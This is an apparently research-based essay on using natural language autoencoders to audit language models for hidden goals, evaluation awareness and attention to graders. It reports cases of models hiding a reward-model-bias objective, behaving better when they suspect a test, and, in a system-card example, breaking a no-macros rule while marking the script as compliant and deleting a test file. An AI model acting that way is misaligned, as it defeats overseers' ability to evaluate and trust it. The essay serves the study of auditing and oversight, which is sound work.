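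In a typical successful run without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the reply included chocolate, and ran the verbalizer over it. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The autoencoder helped agents connect the model's habits to a cause, but it didn't help them find many more habits.

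Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search everything. Agents tended to assume that the problem came from later training, so when they had data from that stage, they spent most of their searches on it.

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. Its dictionary had items for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. We would expect this if the idea was too rare in the training text for the autoencoder to learn an item for it.

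A generic sparse autoencoder may still contain a clue to a hidden objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a copy of the organism based on Llama 3.3 70B resisted every attempt to make it confess in conversation. The researchers then applied a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimal places or recommended a film, and also when it read about the Oxford study. This suggests that these different habits have a common cause. But on ordinary text the feature was active mostly on chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor would have learned little from its label, and the researchers who found it already knew the hidden objective.

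### The right layer and the right weights

The win rate of 12–15% depends on the layer at which the autoencoder was trained, and a real auditor might choose the wrong one. The researchers chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a representation of reward-model bias there. Text from autoencoders trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The researchers also used that later layer in their main quantitative tests, so an auditor who followed their usual practice without already knowing the motive would probably have missed it.

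The verbalizer also started as a copy of the organism, as it would have to in an audit of a model with no clean version. Its weights therefore contained the Oxford study before it read any activations. Oracles trained on a secret-keeping model learned to suppress the secret, whereas this verbalizer mentioned reward-model bias more as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike halfway through. The reconstruction objective doesn't penalise a verbalizer for mentioning the secret when doing so helps distinguish one activation from another.

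The decoder may have read the study's name from the activations or recalled it from the documents it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that brought out the organism's latent knowledge, which is compatible with both explanations. Either would tell an auditor something about the organism, because only a model trained on those documents could name the study.

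The decoder's descriptions reveal what the model knows, but the auditor is looking for a motive. A copy of Haiku that had read the same documents but never learned to act on them might produce similar descriptions. Running the audit on that copy would show how much of the win rate depends on the goal. For the medical model, a description that mentioned graders would be much weaker evidence than one that named a study no other model had read about.

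### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Anthropic has used these autoencoders most often to look for evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test gives little evidence about how it will behave in real use. In one simulated scenario, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and researchers check whether Claude resorts to blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer described the situation as a constructed scenario meant to manipulate the model.

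To measure this across many conversations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each one and had another model grade the 50 descriptions. They counted the model as aware in a conversation if any description indicated that it took the conversation for a test. It was aware in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in words. Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

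The "any of 50" rule makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of conversations. In a sample of real coding sessions, it flagged 2 out of 50, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. Rates just above 5% could therefore be noise, but a rate of 26% is hard to explain that way.

The researchers then tried to change the model's measured awareness of being tested. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to its activations raised this awareness on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help with the result. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every rewritten evaluation, although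 several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

So the measure responds to something about tests, but it is less clear that it responds to a belief held by the model. A verbalizer would also report fewer tests after the rewriting if it had been recovering the wording of exam questions and concluding on its own that they came from an exam. The steering experiment left the prompts unchanged, but it added what the verbalizer then described.

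The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. On the blackmail evaluation, it gave a lower rate than reading the model's replies did. The replies were thousands of tokens long, and the model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of each. If 20 tokens out of 4,000 contain the evidence, a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them about 22% of the time. Sampling isn't the whole explanation, though, because descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either.

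### Editing a belief about reward

The reconstructor provides a way to test whether a model uses what the verbalizer describes. Researchers can edit a description, convert both versions back into activations and add the difference to the model:

v = R(edited description) − R(original description)

where R is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt in which a user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt shows that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

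This is better evidence than a description alone, because the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number. But the user had also asked for an odd number, so the vector might have made the model generally more obedient. A prompt where the user and the reward both favour odd numbers would distinguish these explanations, since a model that expected a penalty for odd numbers should then choose even ones more often. The original behaviour was also fragile, and it didn't appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

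Similar signs of attention to a grader have appeared in real training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a task that the model was supposed to complete without macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its script indicating that it hadn't. The verbalizer described this as a trick to get past a checker, although the model had written nothing about being checked. In another case, the model deleted a test file, and about 10% of tokens had descriptions involving a grader. The prompt in that case had mentioned rewards, which may partly explain the descriptions. Anthropic did not test whether the model's attention to a grader caused either action.

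### What later system cards measured

For the same system card, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to a large set of simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of them unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the rate was 0.3%. A linear probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so either at least one was often wrong or they were measuring different things.

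Anthropic also suppressed representations of testing and monitoring in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. Most of the control vectors had smaller effects or no clear effect. This suggests that the model uses some of these representations, and that it behaves slightly better in tests than it would if it did not suspect it was being tested or monitored.

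The rates have not fallen since. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading significant, and notes that the model doesn't always put either into words. By November, Mythos 5.2 was scoring as evaluation-aware in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. (These figures come from a different procedure, in which an investigator with several interpretability tools reviews each conversation, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6%.)

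To count towards the 43%, a conversation must contain evidence that awareness affected a concrete choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the November card gives little indication of what the model would otherwise have chosen. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If it would have made much the same choices anyway, 43% is less alarming than it sounds. Without a comparison like the one for Mythos Preview, an overseer can't tell which is closer to the truth.

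### False statements that help the reconstructor

All these measurements depend on descriptions that contain many false statements. The verbalizer's description of a short poem about a rabbit included a quotation about wearing a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about the theme of a passage were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person or thing and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a claim more when it recurs across several tokens, because such claims were more often true.

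They had expected training to reduce these errors, since deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the error rate stayed about the same in their own runs. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, errors and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the original text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims.

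The same descriptions were informative enough that a reader who saw only the description could pick the passage's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may also have been true, because Lek and colleagues checked claims against the text. A correct report of a goal that the text never mentions would count as unsupported.

Descriptions can be informative even when they are very inaccurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an extreme case by having Claude write deliberately false guesses for the preparatory stage. After reinforcement learning, the resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Both versions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which seems to account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. The false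 claims may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to interpret.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the description is true. If a verbalizer wrote "Portuguese fishing village" for every activation about textiles and for no others, the reconstructor would soon learn to reconstruct textile activations from that phrase. Denamganaï cites a closely related decoder whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

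Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code between the two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is in the words' meaning. Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions lowered the FVE substantially. At least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so this result fits the idea that some false claims help the reconstructor.

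"The assistant is trying to get a high score" is a claim about a theme, and such claims are the more reliable kind. But researchers measured that reliability on claims they could check against a text, and a claim about a motive can't be checked that way.

### What a silent audit is worth

An agent might audit the medical model with a natural language autoencoder and find no hidden goal. Developers rely on results of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses its alignment assessment as one argument that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledges, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

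How much a silent audit should reassure the overseer depends on how often the audit would have succeeded if the goal were there. Let π be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Take a starting probability of 10% and assume no false alarms. With a detection rate of 15%, the calculation is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.9), or about 8.6%. The other rates give:

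| Audit | Detection rate | Probability of a hidden goal after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools, no training data | 3% | 9.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder, lower figure | 12% | 8.9% |
| Natural language autoencoder, higher figure | 15% | 8.6% |
| Hypothetical stronger audit | 91% | 1.0% |

The autoencoder made an audit at least four times as likely to succeed, which is a real advance for an auditor looking for leads. But if the auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden goal, finding nothing with the autoencoder lowers that probability by less than one and a half percentage points. To lower it to 1%, an audit would have to catch about nine out of ten hidden goals.

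False alarms weaken the evidence further. With a detection rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of a hidden goal is 9.0% if an audit reports none and only 25% if it reports one. We can't estimate the false-alarm rate from the win rate on the organism, because the organism had a hidden goal. Measuring it would require auditing models without one, using a verbalizer that often writes false statements.

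Repeating the audit would give the overseer limited reassurance, because every run would use the same autoencoder, trained at the same layer. If each run had an independent 15% chance of detecting a hidden goal, ten runs that found nothing would lower the probability of such a goal from 10% to 2.1%. But suppose the autoencoder cannot reveal half of all hidden goals, and each run has a 30% chance of detecting any of the others, which again averages 15%. Ten runs that found nothing would then lower the probability only to 5.4%, and no number of further runs could bring it below 5.3%. An autoencoder trained at a different layer, or a different kind of tool, would be more informative than another run.

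The detection rate to assume for the medical model is also unknown. It could be lower than 12–15%, because no earlier research shows which layer to read to find the goal, and no invented study has given the goal a name. A better auditing agent could raise it. Anthropic has started to test its own audits by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and then auditing them blind. It did not train these models to avoid detection, so an audit that catches them could still miss a model that has learned to do so.
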